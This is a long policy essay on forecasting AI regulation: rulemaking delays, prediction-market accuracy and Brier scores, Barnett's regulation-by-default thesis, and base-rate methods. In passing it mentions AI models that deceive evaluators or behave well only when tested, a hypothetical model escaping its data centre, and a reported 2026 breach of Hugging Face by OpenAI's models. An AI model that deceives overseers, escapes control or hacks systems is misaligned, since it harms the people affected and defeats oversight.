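The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 after the financial crisis, is the best-documented recent example. It required hundreds of new rules, and the law firm Davis Polk tracked their progress. By July 2013, the deadlines for 279 rules had passed. Agencies had finished 107 of those rules but not the other 172, or 62 percent. They had not yet published proposals for 64 of the overdue rules. Two years later, they had finished 247 of the 390 rules on Davis Polk's list and had still not proposed 83.

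One of these rules would make oil, gas and mining companies disclose what they pay to governments. The Securities and Exchange Commission was due to issue it in April 2011 and did so in August 2012. A court struck it down in 2013. The commission issued a second version in 2016, which Congress revoked in early 2017, and a third, weaker version in December 2020. The statute requiring the rule stayed in force throughout.

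Federal work on AI has a similar record. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that checked public records for 45 federal AI requirements and could verify that agencies had carried out only some of them, fewer than 40 percent. Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it, so the true share could be higher.

Nearly all of these figures concern rules that an agency still had to write. They are much weaker evidence about a statute that is complete when it passes, such as the GDPR, which applied on schedule. A forecaster should therefore check how much of a law depends on standards, regulations or offices that do not exist yet. The AI Act's high-risk duties, for example, depended on all three.

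### Who stays after the vote

Public attention usually fades after a law passes, but the companies that have to comply remain interested, because the law will cost them money every year. Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, studied what happened to the Volcker Rule, the part of Dodd-Frank that limits banks' trading with their own money. Regulators received about 8,000 letters from the public, most of them copies of a form letter. Between July 2010 and October 2011, financial firms, their trade groups and their lawyers accounted for roughly 93 percent of agencies' meetings about the rule. Despite this access, the final rule of 2013 was stricter than many banks wanted.

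The work also moves to bodies where companies have more expertise than their critics. In the EU, the engineering detail of the AI Act went to a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. A 2025 study by Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the committee's members came from companies and consultancies, and about 9 percent from civil society. This is partly unavoidable, since people who build AI systems know most about testing them. But according to Niestadt, two telecommunications associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, wanted the high-risk duties to start only a year after the standards were in place. A slow committee could then have delayed those duties indefinitely.

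Each approaching deadline also gives opponents another chance to renegotiate. In a February 2026 statement, DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include the largest technology companies, urged lawmakers to secure the delay quickly and then review the Act's substance (DIGITALEUROPE, 2026). In Colorado, lawmakers removed the central duty after a delay and a review.

One delay can also make another more likely. A company that spent money preparing for August 2026 has learned that its competitors were wiser to wait. If more companies wait next time, more will be unprepared at the new deadline, which will strengthen their case for another extension. The EU's law against products linked to deforestation was due to apply to large companies from December 2024, but lawmakers postponed it twice, by a year each time.

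### When a delay makes sense

Some postponements are reasonable. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) argues that companies could not realistically comply with the high-risk rules without standards, guidance and working authorities. A company could try to interpret a broad requirement such as "human oversight" for itself, but it might have to redo the work once the standard came out. In 2023 the EU gave makers of older medical devices until 2027 or 2028 to meet its new rules, because there were too few approved bodies to certify all the devices and hospitals risked losing needed equipment. Keeping the original date would probably not have left patients better off.

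The case for delaying the AI Act is weaker than the medical one, because following the standards is voluntary and most stand-alone systems do not need outside certification. The EU could have let the duties begin and held back fines for a year, as South Korea did with its AI law. Companies would have had to start the work, and regulators would have learned which requirements caused trouble. But large customers might have refused to buy any system whose legal status was unclear, which would have hurt small suppliers most.

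Critics who think the Act asks too much are not satisfied either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only gained time. If Raposo is right that the high-risk duties are excessive, companies will object to them as strongly in 2027 as they did in 2025.

The lawmakers tried to prevent a second postponement by telling the Commission, in the amendment's preamble, to have standards and guidance ready in time "to avoid further delays". When the first standard came out in October 2026, the standards bodies had 14 months left to finish the others, and companies will need part of that time to apply them.

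## How accurate have forecasts of AI regulation been?

Anyone can score a forecast once its deadline has passed, as long as the forecaster gave a probability and said exactly what would count as the forecast coming true. Politicians and lawyers rarely do this, so most usable forecasts of AI regulation come from crowd-forecasting sites and prediction markets. Crowd-forecasting sites ask volunteers for probabilities and combine the answers. Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 45 cents implies a chance of about 45 percent.

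### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose one person gives a law a 1 percent chance of passing and another gives it 40 percent.

| Forecast | Score if the law does not pass | Score if the law passes |
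|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01² = 0.0001 | 0.99² = 0.9801 |
| 40% | 0.40² = 0.16 | 0.60² = 0.36 |

The first person scores far better if the law fails but far worse if it passes, because squaring the error penalises confident mistakes heavily.

A single outcome can't show which forecast was more reasonable. If the true chance was 10 percent, the 1 percent forecast would have an average Brier score of 0.098 over many similar cases, and the 40 percent forecast would average 0.18. A forecast of exactly 10 percent would have the lowest possible average, 0.09.

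### The forecasts that have resolved

The most precisely defined forecast is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes ...*, a crowd-forecasting question with a deadline of 1 January 2026. To count, a law had to name AI explicitly and create binding requirements, such as mandatory safety standards or prohibited uses. Executive orders, agency regulations under existing laws, research funding and general privacy laws did not count. The crowd's final forecast was a 1 percent chance, and no such law passed.

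According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, the crowd's forecast was 1 percent in both mid-July and early December. Congress still had more than five months to act in July, so the low forecast did not depend on the year being nearly over.

In Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025), the crowd gave a 3 percent chance that the Senate would pass a budget bill containing a moratorium on state AI laws. This is weak evidence of foresight, since the question opened on 6 June and the figure had not moved for a month. The forecast therefore probably dates from after 1 July, when the Senate removed the proposed moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

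Traders betting real money were much less sure about a federal law. In May 2025, a Yes contract on Kalshi's *AI regulation becomes federal law this year?* cost 45 cents. Some buyers may have expected the TAKE IT DOWN Act to count, since the House had passed it in late April and President Trump signed it on 19 May. It did not count because it restricts the publication of fake intimate images and does not limit how anyone creates, trains or uses a language model, according to *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* on the trading app Robinhood. By December, the contract cost 1 cent on Robinhood.

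In both January and June, the law firm Steptoe's tracker of selected AI bills (2026) listed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act as enacted.

Metaculus and Manifold, a market that mainly uses play money, also had forecasts for 2025. In September, a list of related questions beside Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) showed a 5 percent chance of a federal AI bill. In July, a similar list beside Manifold's *Will the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* showed a 15 percent chance of federal regulation of AI development, 47 percent for a California AI safety bill and 63 percent for a New York one. California's governor signed SB 53 in September, and New York's signed the RAISE Act in December.

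Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* shows how bad a neglected market's forecasts can be. About two weeks before the end of 2025, it put the chance of an American AI safety law being in force by then at 34 percent. It also gave a 69 percent chance of a law before 2029 but only 66 percent before 2030, which is inconsistent because any law in force before 2029 is also in force before 2030. Anyone could have profited by correcting these prices, but nobody had.

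| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI law in 2025 | RAND Forecasting Initiative, July: 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Federal AI law in 2025 | Kalshi, May: 45% | No | 0.2025 |
| Federal AI law in 2025 | Manifold, July: 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| Federal AI law in 2025 | Metaculus, September: 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Federal AI safety law in force before 2026 | Manifold, December: 34% | No | 0.1156 |
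| Senate passes a moratorium on state AI laws | Good Judgment Open, probably after the vote: 3% | No | 0.0009 |
| California AI safety law in 2025 | Manifold, July: 47% | Yes | 0.2809 |
| New York AI safety law in 2025 | Manifold, July: 63% | Yes | 0.1369 |

The table has eight forecasts but only four events, because the first five rows all depend on Congress passing nothing in 2025. Four events are too few to tell whether any of these sites is well calibrated, that is, whether events it gives a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten. Longer-range predictions, such as Matthew Barnett's argument that societies will end up regulating AI heavily, can't be checked yet.

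A forecast's score also depends on when it is read. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, a blog that runs a yearly forecasting contest with Metaculus, complained that many of the 2025 questions were "linear interpolation from base rate to zero". When a question is about whether something will happen by 31 December, its probability should fall with every uneventful month. Struct, a site that records trades on the prediction market Polymarket, shows that the last trades on whether the U.S. would enact an AI safety bill in 2025 priced Yes at a tenth of a cent. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* confirms that the market resolved No, so those trades score almost perfectly, but they came too late to help anyone plan.

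The two state laws are the most useful results for anyone who follows only Congress. Manifold's traders gave both close to even odds and were slightly too pessimistic on average, although New York's bill had already passed the legislature by then. Neither question covered how strong the law would be, and New York's governor signed a weaker version than the legislature had passed.

### One executive order, several answers

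The executive order of 2 June 2026 is a good test of how wording affects a forecast because it encourages developers to give the government early access to new models but does not require it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) notes that the White House had said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models.

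Whether the order counted as AI regulation depended on which question a forecaster had answered.

| Question | What counts | Does the June order count? |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: AI safety bill before 2027 | A federal statute that bans or limits certain AI systems, training or uses, or requires human oversight | No, because it is not a statute |
| Metaculus and Manifold: AI safety statute or executive order in 2026 | A new safety requirement on private companies, based on a model's general capability | No, because it requires nothing of them |
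| Kalshi: Trump orders federal review of AI models | A presidential action that sets up federal review before release | Probably |
| Polymarket: Trump orders federal review by 30 June | A federal process for reviewing or approving releases; non-binding statements do not count | Traders disagreed |

Prices in the last market show the disagreement. Orrery's *Trump orders federal review of AI model releases by June 30?* (2026) records that Yes cost 18 cents early on 31 May. It reached 94 cents within an hour on the day of the signing, fell to 69 cents in the next hour, and stood at 60 cents two days later. The order was public by then, so the remaining uncertainty was about whether a voluntary process met the question's rules or was ruled out as non-binding.

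Kalshi's rules did not require the review to be mandatory. On 9 May, according to Octagon AI (2026), Kalshi's traders gave an order an 18 percent chance by the end of May, 38 percent by the end of June and 55 percent by the end of the year. Someone who bought the June contract at 38 cents forecast the event well, but it would have been wrong to read that price as the chance of a binding rule.

An automated trader on Manifold made roughly this mistake. In May, the market *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at about 31 percent, and the trader had earlier put the chance at 12 percent. After reports that the White House was considering mandatory vetting, an AI model produced a new estimate of 45 percent, and the trader switched its bet to Yes. The order came within weeks, but without the requirement the bet needed to win.

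The Metaculus question *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* was still open in July, when its 820 forecasters put the chance at 21 percent. Users cited the "watered down" order as a reason to lower the forecast and the government's request that OpenAI stagger a release as a reason to raise it.

The Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic on 12 June, which took two models off the market, was the strongest control that the American government placed on an AI model that year. It would not settle any of the four questions in the table as Yes, because it was neither a statute nor an executive order, and Kalshi's rules exclude actions by cabinet members.

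Whether a statute counts as AI regulation also depends on the forecasting question's wording. Under the terms in Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION*, a law that stopped Americans from using a foreign chatbot would count, although it would put no duty on any American developer. A ban on AI companions for children would probably count for Polymarket, which includes limits on particular uses, but it would not count for Metaculus, which excludes rules aimed at a specific application or audience.

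In November 2025, the creator of a Manifold market on federal preemption ruled that an executive order would not count. Three weeks later Trump signed an order against state AI laws, which would have caused a dispute without that ruling. When a Polymarket outcome is disputed, holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on it, and Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem* reports concern that a small group of them can decide the result. Traders can keep buying and selling during the vote, so the price may partly reflect how they expect the voters to interpret the contract.

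### How much the prices mean

Forecasts of a federal AI statute in 2026 have varied widely. Kalshi's contract stood at 32 percent in March, according to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* fell from 28 percent in mid-May to 9 percent on 3 June, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*. Congress had passed no such law by early December.

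The fall from 28 to 9 percent took only about $1,300 of trading. The total traded on the market since it opened rose from $98,173 to $99,437 over the same weeks. One person with a modest budget could have moved the price that far, so the fall may not reflect a strong reaction to news.

Asterisk (2026), a magazine study by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, covers questions on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to March 2026, about 5,700 of which had resolved and dealt with potentially useful subjects. More trading was associated with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days. The study found that heavily traded policy markets were accurate, but the typical policy market in 2025 had only about $30,000 of trading. It judged the AI markets, mostly bets on which company had the best model, too poor to guide decisions, including a policymaker's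 choice of AI rules.

The AI safety bill market has run for months and has had more trading than the typical policy market, so it should be more accurate than most. Its price is a reasonable starting point for a forecast, but a change of a few points in one week means little.

Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* had separate forecasts for different kinds of rule, showing differences that a single forecast for "AI regulation" would hide. In October 2025, traders put the chance of passing before January 2027 at 43 percent for limits on deepfakes, 23 percent for more liability for harm caused by AI, and 13 percent for limits on models above a certain size. The order is plausible, since Congress has tended to pass narrow laws with few opponents.

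### Politicians, lawyers and commentators

Informal predictions are harder to score because few include a number. Metaverse Law gave a 60 percent chance of a federal privacy law in 2019. No such law passed, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent. Daniel Solove was right to call the odds of the same law "fairly low," but his prediction can't be scored without a number.

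Politicians have done badly at predicting when AI laws will arrive. In 2023, Chuck Schumer said that legislation was months away, and Peter Kyle said that Britain would have an AI bill in 2025. Both wanted the laws, and politicians announce dates partly to help bring laws about, so their predictions are better read as statements of intent.

People inside a government sometimes have useful information. On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said an order on AI models might be signed within two weeks, and described a review like the one for new drugs. Octagon AI noted that the White House was dismissing such reports as speculation at the time. Officials did plan a signing about two weeks later, then cancelled it. Hassett was nearly right about the timing but wrong about the content, since the order Trump signed in June made nothing mandatory.

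Lawyers and policy analysts have been more cautious. After the moratorium's defeat, Republicans needed Democratic votes in the Senate to override state AI laws, which gave supporters of federal safety rules a chance to bargain. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* predicted that, most likely, "nothing will come of this opportunity". That prediction has been right so far, and it is consistent with the crowds' low forecasts for a federal statute.

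The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, was due to grade its prediction about an executive order against state AI laws in its October 2026 edition. Trump signed an order in December 2025, but it leaves the dispute to the courts, so grading even this prediction takes some judgement. Public grading like this is more useful than most commentary, although the forecasters are grading themselves.

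### Why errors about AI progress may not carry over

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and the general public had expected far too little progress. AI experts did better but also expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that models would score only 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

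Underestimates of AI progress don't imply that forecasts of AI law are also too low. Several companies improve AI at once, so when one fails, the others continue, but a federal law needs a series of approvals, and one refusal can stop it. *From Proposals to Enactment*, a study presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, measures the share of AI bills that Congress either passes or rejects. The remaining bills stay pending, and better AI models don't by themselves move them forward.

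The results for 2025 fit this difference. The two least accurate forecasts of a federal statute, 45 and 34 percent, were too high, while Todd found that most forecasts of AI progress were too low. But one year of congressional inaction is weak evidence for a general rule, and Manifold's traders slightly underestimated state regulation.

Faster AI progress can still affect government action indirectly. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and by mid-June the White House had issued its order and the Commerce Department its directive, neither of which required a new law. A forecaster who expected AI to improve quickly had good reason to raise the odds of executive action that summer, but much less reason to raise the odds of a statute.

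## Is AI likely to break the pattern?

In late 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that society would regulate AI by default, as it had regulated many earlier technologies. The missing privacy and antitrust laws are a reason to doubt this, but AI alarms people more than online tracking did.

### Barnett's argument

Barnett was answering people who fear an AI catastrophe, many of whose scenarios assumed that the public and governments would hardly react as AI became more dangerous. Barnett expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI improved, for three reasons. People think ahead and often take expert advice. AI will improve visibly over years, so researchers will have time to demonstrate its dangers. And people naturally care about safety.

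Barnett's evidence came from 2023: Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit, a Senate hearing, and a statement by leading scientists that AI might cause human extinction. AI had done little harm by then, so Barnett expected a stronger reaction once it did more.

Barnett put the chance that the United States would adopt certain AI safety rules before 2035 at 60 to 90 percent. The rules would include sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models, such as behaving well only during testing. Developers might have to watch a model in a simulated world, question altered copies of it, or check its answers with a second model that works as a lie detector. If AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world before 2035, his range rises to 75 to 94 percent.

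In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the philosopher Stefan Schubert had already named the mistake that Barnett was criticising. He argued that forecasters too often expect people to sleepwalk into disaster. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. People also state warnings as predictions, because "this will happen" motivates others more than "this will happen unless we act". One of Schubert's examples is the Y2K bug, which threatened computers that stored years as two digits.

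Societies do sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, and Schubert claimed only that people overestimate how often this happens. His argument covers any kind of action, not only regulation. Programmers, for example, fixed most Y2K problems without a law telling them how. Society could therefore avoid an AI disaster without the binding rules Barnett predicted.

Barnett's own examples have held up badly. Trump revoked Biden's order, and Britain, which hosted the summit, still has no law on frontier AI. One reader of Barnett's argument had worried that governments would delay or water down their plans, and asked how often such political talk had led to action. Others objected that the 2023 measures had not come by default, because AI safety advocates had worked hard for them. That objection is weaker, because China, where such advocates had little influence, had rules on deepfakes and recommendation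 algorithms by early 2023.

The forecast is still unresolved. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, but it does not require them to test for deception.

### Do people forget AI incidents?

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wrote a scenario of the coming decades. In it, someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, one model tries to escape its data centre, and a medical model hacks a large group of computers. The public is concerned, but the news is "as quickly forgotten as an oil spill in the 2010s".

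Schubert found this implausible. People understand oil spills and do not expect each one to be worse than the last, whereas an AI incident would involve a poorly understood technology that is quickly becoming more powerful. Even oil spills can have lasting effects on regulation. After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, the US Interior Department broke up the agency that regulated offshore drilling and tightened its safety rules, although Congress passed no major safety law.

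The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 resembled two of Hobbhahn's imaginary incidents. Soon afterwards, House members Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, worked on the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. It would also let federal officials step in if a system was causing harm. Four months after the breach, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) still described it as a cause of calls for regulation.

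Hobbhahn's scenario was therefore wrong about how long people would pay attention, although later incidents and a public resignation at Anthropic also kept the subject in the news. It has been more accurate about the result. In September the Senate blocked a similar shutdown bill from Republican John Kennedy, and Congress has passed no law in response to the breach.

Barnett's second reason, that progress will be visible, may also become less true. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their strongest internal models. If companies keep those models to themselves, the public will see less of the progress that is expected to worry it.

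### What a Democratic Congress could pass

Democrats won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats in November, with a few races still undecided, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). With those numbers, they would need five Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need about 12 Republicans in the Senate and 34 in the House.

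*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) makes the forecast that is easiest to check. Hashim suspects that in the first few months of 2027 Congress will pass a bill requiring the government to test and approve the most powerful models. This bill would be stronger than the FRONTIER Act, the federal proposal from Obernolte and Trahan. Hashim expects some Republicans to defy Trump after a heavy election defeat, and thinks Trump might sign the bill because AI companies will soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president.

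Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. He has also repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, so Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) gives any such legislation "steep odds".

Forecasts based on party control have been wrong before. Democrats held both chambers of Congress and the presidency in 2021 and 2022 but passed neither the privacy bill nor the self-preferencing bill. They are stronger in the Senate now than they were then, when their majority depended on the vice president's tie-breaking vote, but they no longer hold the presidency. Hashim's timetable also looks optimistic, since the stablecoin law took five months from introduction to signature even with the support of its industry and the president.

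Supporters could attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year, as Ed Mills of the investment firm Raymond James suggested. Trump vetoed one such bill, the annual defence bill, in December 2020, partly because it left in place the law that protects online platforms from lawsuits over users' posts, and Congress overrode him within ten days. But that bill had passed with large majorities from both parties, and a future bill could lose Republican votes if it included a disputed AI section.

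Legislators also have more existing law to draw on than they did in 2023, when Schumer had a timetable but no bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds four measures that recur in state and foreign laws on frontier AI, including written safety plans and risk assessments. In Kingdon's terms, there is now a recognised problem and a ready proposal, and the obstacle is politics.

The election result is a poor guide to what Democrats will pass first. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed AI guardrails and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Schumer, who is likely to become majority leader again, listed data centres' effect on electricity bills among his priorities. Congress could easily pass an AI law in 2027 that doesn't address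 dangerous models.

Public support for AI rules also has a precedent in data privacy. In a Reuters poll published in October 2026, most voters wanted new AI rules. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 75 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of what companies do with personal data, but they did not get a federal law.

### When the industry asks for limits

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

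The nearest precedent is the attempt to regulate experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Leading scientists called for a pause in some of these experiments in 1974, and in 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that bound the institutions it funded. Congress considered several bills to cover everyone else but passed none.

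Company leaders went further than their employees. In June, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). That month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. By mid-July, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulation. All three supported independent testing but disagreed about the federal government's role, according to *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026).

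On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation that would require companies to assess risks, admit outside evaluators and wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. It would also let the government block training or releases. VandeHei and Allen quote his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." The same day Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Labs could agree on such limits voluntarily, so OpenAI's proposal would become a binding rule only if governments enacted it.

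Industry has asked for regulation before. In September 2019 the chief executives of 51 large American companies wrote to congressional leaders asking for a federal privacy law. By May 2023 AI companies were asking Congress for safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve* (2023). A year later, OpenAI opposed California's strict safety bill. A company's support for regulation in principle is therefore weak evidence that it will support a specific bill.

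The 2026 requests do seem more serious. The executives of 2019 stood to gain from a national law that replaced state laws. Amodei's plan would slow Anthropic's own products, and VandeHei and Allen report that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. Few companies in the earlier cases gave up anything comparable while waiting for a law.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small, customised models cannot. This objection is weak against Anthropic's June proposal because it covers only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The objection would be stronger if Congress extended the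 rules to small models that anyone can download and modify, which also worry safety advocates.

Anthropic could still benefit from a slower race, which would make it harder for rivals to overtake the leader. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is currently winning and questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf wants regulation and Sacks does not, but both distrust a plan from the leading company. Opponents can use the charge of regulatory capture without proving it, since they only need to persuade 41 senators or the president.

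The two sides may be closest on liability. In September, Sacks said product liability, rather than government approval, should discipline AI companies, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Trahan plans a bill to clarify when companies are responsible for harm their systems cause.

### Money and foreign governments

Investors have a lot to lose from AI rules. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the midterms, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development. Hashim noted a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans might affect about 45 percent of planned growth in US data centre capacity. Amodei is also under pressure from investors, because Anthropic is preparing to go public. But large sums at stake are not new, since the platforms that defeated the self-preferencing bill were also among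 the world's richest companies.

Rivalry with China gives opponents of regulation an argument that was less prominent in the privacy debate. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) argued that a patchwork of state AI rules would make it harder for American firms to compete with China. The Trump administration also reportedly pressed the EU to loosen its AI Act, according to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*.

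That argument would lose force if China restricted its own developers. ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026) reports that on 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems. But expected laws have failed to arrive in China too. Its cabinet listed a general AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. And when China did pass a broad privacy law in 2021, Congress did not follow.

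On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Governments rarely work that fast. They took from 2019 to 2024 to agree on the UN's cybercrime treaty. But after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, they agreed by September on a treaty that requires countries to notify others of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. A narrow AI treaty on reporting incidents might therefore be possible within a year, especially after a disaster, but a broad one with independent oversight is much less likely.

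### What to watch until the end of 2028

Most 2026 developments had an earlier equivalent that produced no federal law. The most important differences are companies' willingness to accept costs and the run of visible incidents, which make a federal law more likely for AI than it was for privacy. The table lists events that would help show whether these differences are enough to produce one.

| What to watch | Would favour Barnett's view | Would favour the older pattern |
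|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI bills in Congress | Both chambers pass one by mid-2027 | Committees approve bills that leaders never bring to a vote |
| President Trump | He signs a law with mandatory testing, or Congress overrides his veto | His veto stands, or he signs only a law on data centre costs |
| The next serious incident | Congress or an agency imposes a binding rule within a year | Hearings and new voluntary promises |
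| AI companies | They back a specific bill that leaves stricter state laws in place | They praise regulation and lobby against the text |
| China | It publishes a draft law with duties for frontier developers | The law stays in official plans |
| The UN | Governments agree on a treaty text by November 2027 | They agree only on principles |

The first row will provide evidence soonest, because it tests Hashim's forecast. The row on companies may be the most informative, because Trahan's rewritten bill lacks the preemption that businesses wanted most in 2019.

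Two years without a federal law would be strong evidence against Hashim's forecast but only weak evidence against Barnett's, which has a deadline of 2035. A new president will take office in January 2029, almost six years before that deadline.

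## How can the chance of a rule arriving by a date be estimated?

Hashim expects Congress to pass a strong AI bill within months, but the history of privacy law suggests it will take much longer. A planner can weigh these views by starting with how often comparable rules have arrived, then adjusting for what is different this time.

### Choose comparable cases

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he put together in the 1970s to write an Israeli school textbook on decision making. After about a year, the members privately estimated that a finished draft would take between 18 months and two and a half years more. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert realised that about 40 percent had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. The team carried on anyway, and the book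 took eight more years.

The members had taken what Kahneman calls the inside view, predicting from the details of their own plan. The outside view starts from what happened to similar plans. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic. Kahneman admits that the close match in the textbook case was a fluke, but the outside view was in the right range, unlike the team's own estimates.

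Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, made this into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class, works out how they ended, and places the new case within that range of outcomes. Flyvbjerg (2006) writes in *From Nobel Prize to project management* that the class must be broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable. Those aims conflict, and the choice of class matters a great deal for technology rules.

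The broadest class is every measure introduced in Congress. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature* lists 19,835 measures for the current Congress, of which 140 (0.7 percent) had completed the process by November 2026. That share will rise a little, since Congress tends to pass more laws late in its two-year term. The share in the previous Congress was 1.4 percent.

| Reference class | What counts as success | Share that succeeded |
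|---|---|---|
| Measures introduced in Congress, 2023–2024 | Completed the process | 1.4% |
| State AI bills introduced in 2025 | Enacted | 12% |
| Issues that federal lobbyists worked on, 1999–2002 | Any policy change within about four years | 41% |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of almost 30. The 41 percent from the 98-issue lobbying study is too high for a new binding rule. The 1.4 percent is too low for a serious proposal, because members introduce thousands of bills they never expect to pass.

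The share also depends on how bills are counted. Rogers (2025) counts 636 bills passed in the 2023–2024 Congress, more than twice LegiScan's figure, presumably because the larger number includes measures that never became law. LegiScan's method undercounts, because when Congress folds several bills into one package, they count as a single law, as Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) explains. The 1998 children's privacy law passed inside a spending bill, so a count of separate bills would probably record it as a failure.

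A better reference class for a bill like the FRONTIER Act would be technology bills that cleared a full committee and proposed new duties for large companies. A forecaster would have to compile that list by hand. Until someone does, it is safer to estimate the chance with two or three classes and see whether the plan would change.

### Turn a run of failures into a rate

Congress has not passed a comprehensive privacy law since the 2019 push for one. If it doesn't pass one in the last weeks of 2026, that will make eight years without one, counting 2019. Those eight years wouldn't show that the chance is zero, just as eight coin tosses without a head wouldn't show that the coin can't land heads.

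Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate this chance. If an event has happened S times in T trials, the estimated chance of it happening in the next trial is (S + 1)/(T + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

For the privacy law, S is 0 and T is 8, so the chance of a law in 2027 is 1/10. If none passes that year, the chance for 2028 is 1/11. The chance that no law passes in either year is 9/10 × 10/11, or 9/11, which leaves a 2/11 chance, about 18 percent, of a law by the end of 2028. When there are no past successes, the same result can be found by dividing the number of years ahead by the sum of past years, years ahead and one, which here gives 2/(8 + 2 + 1).

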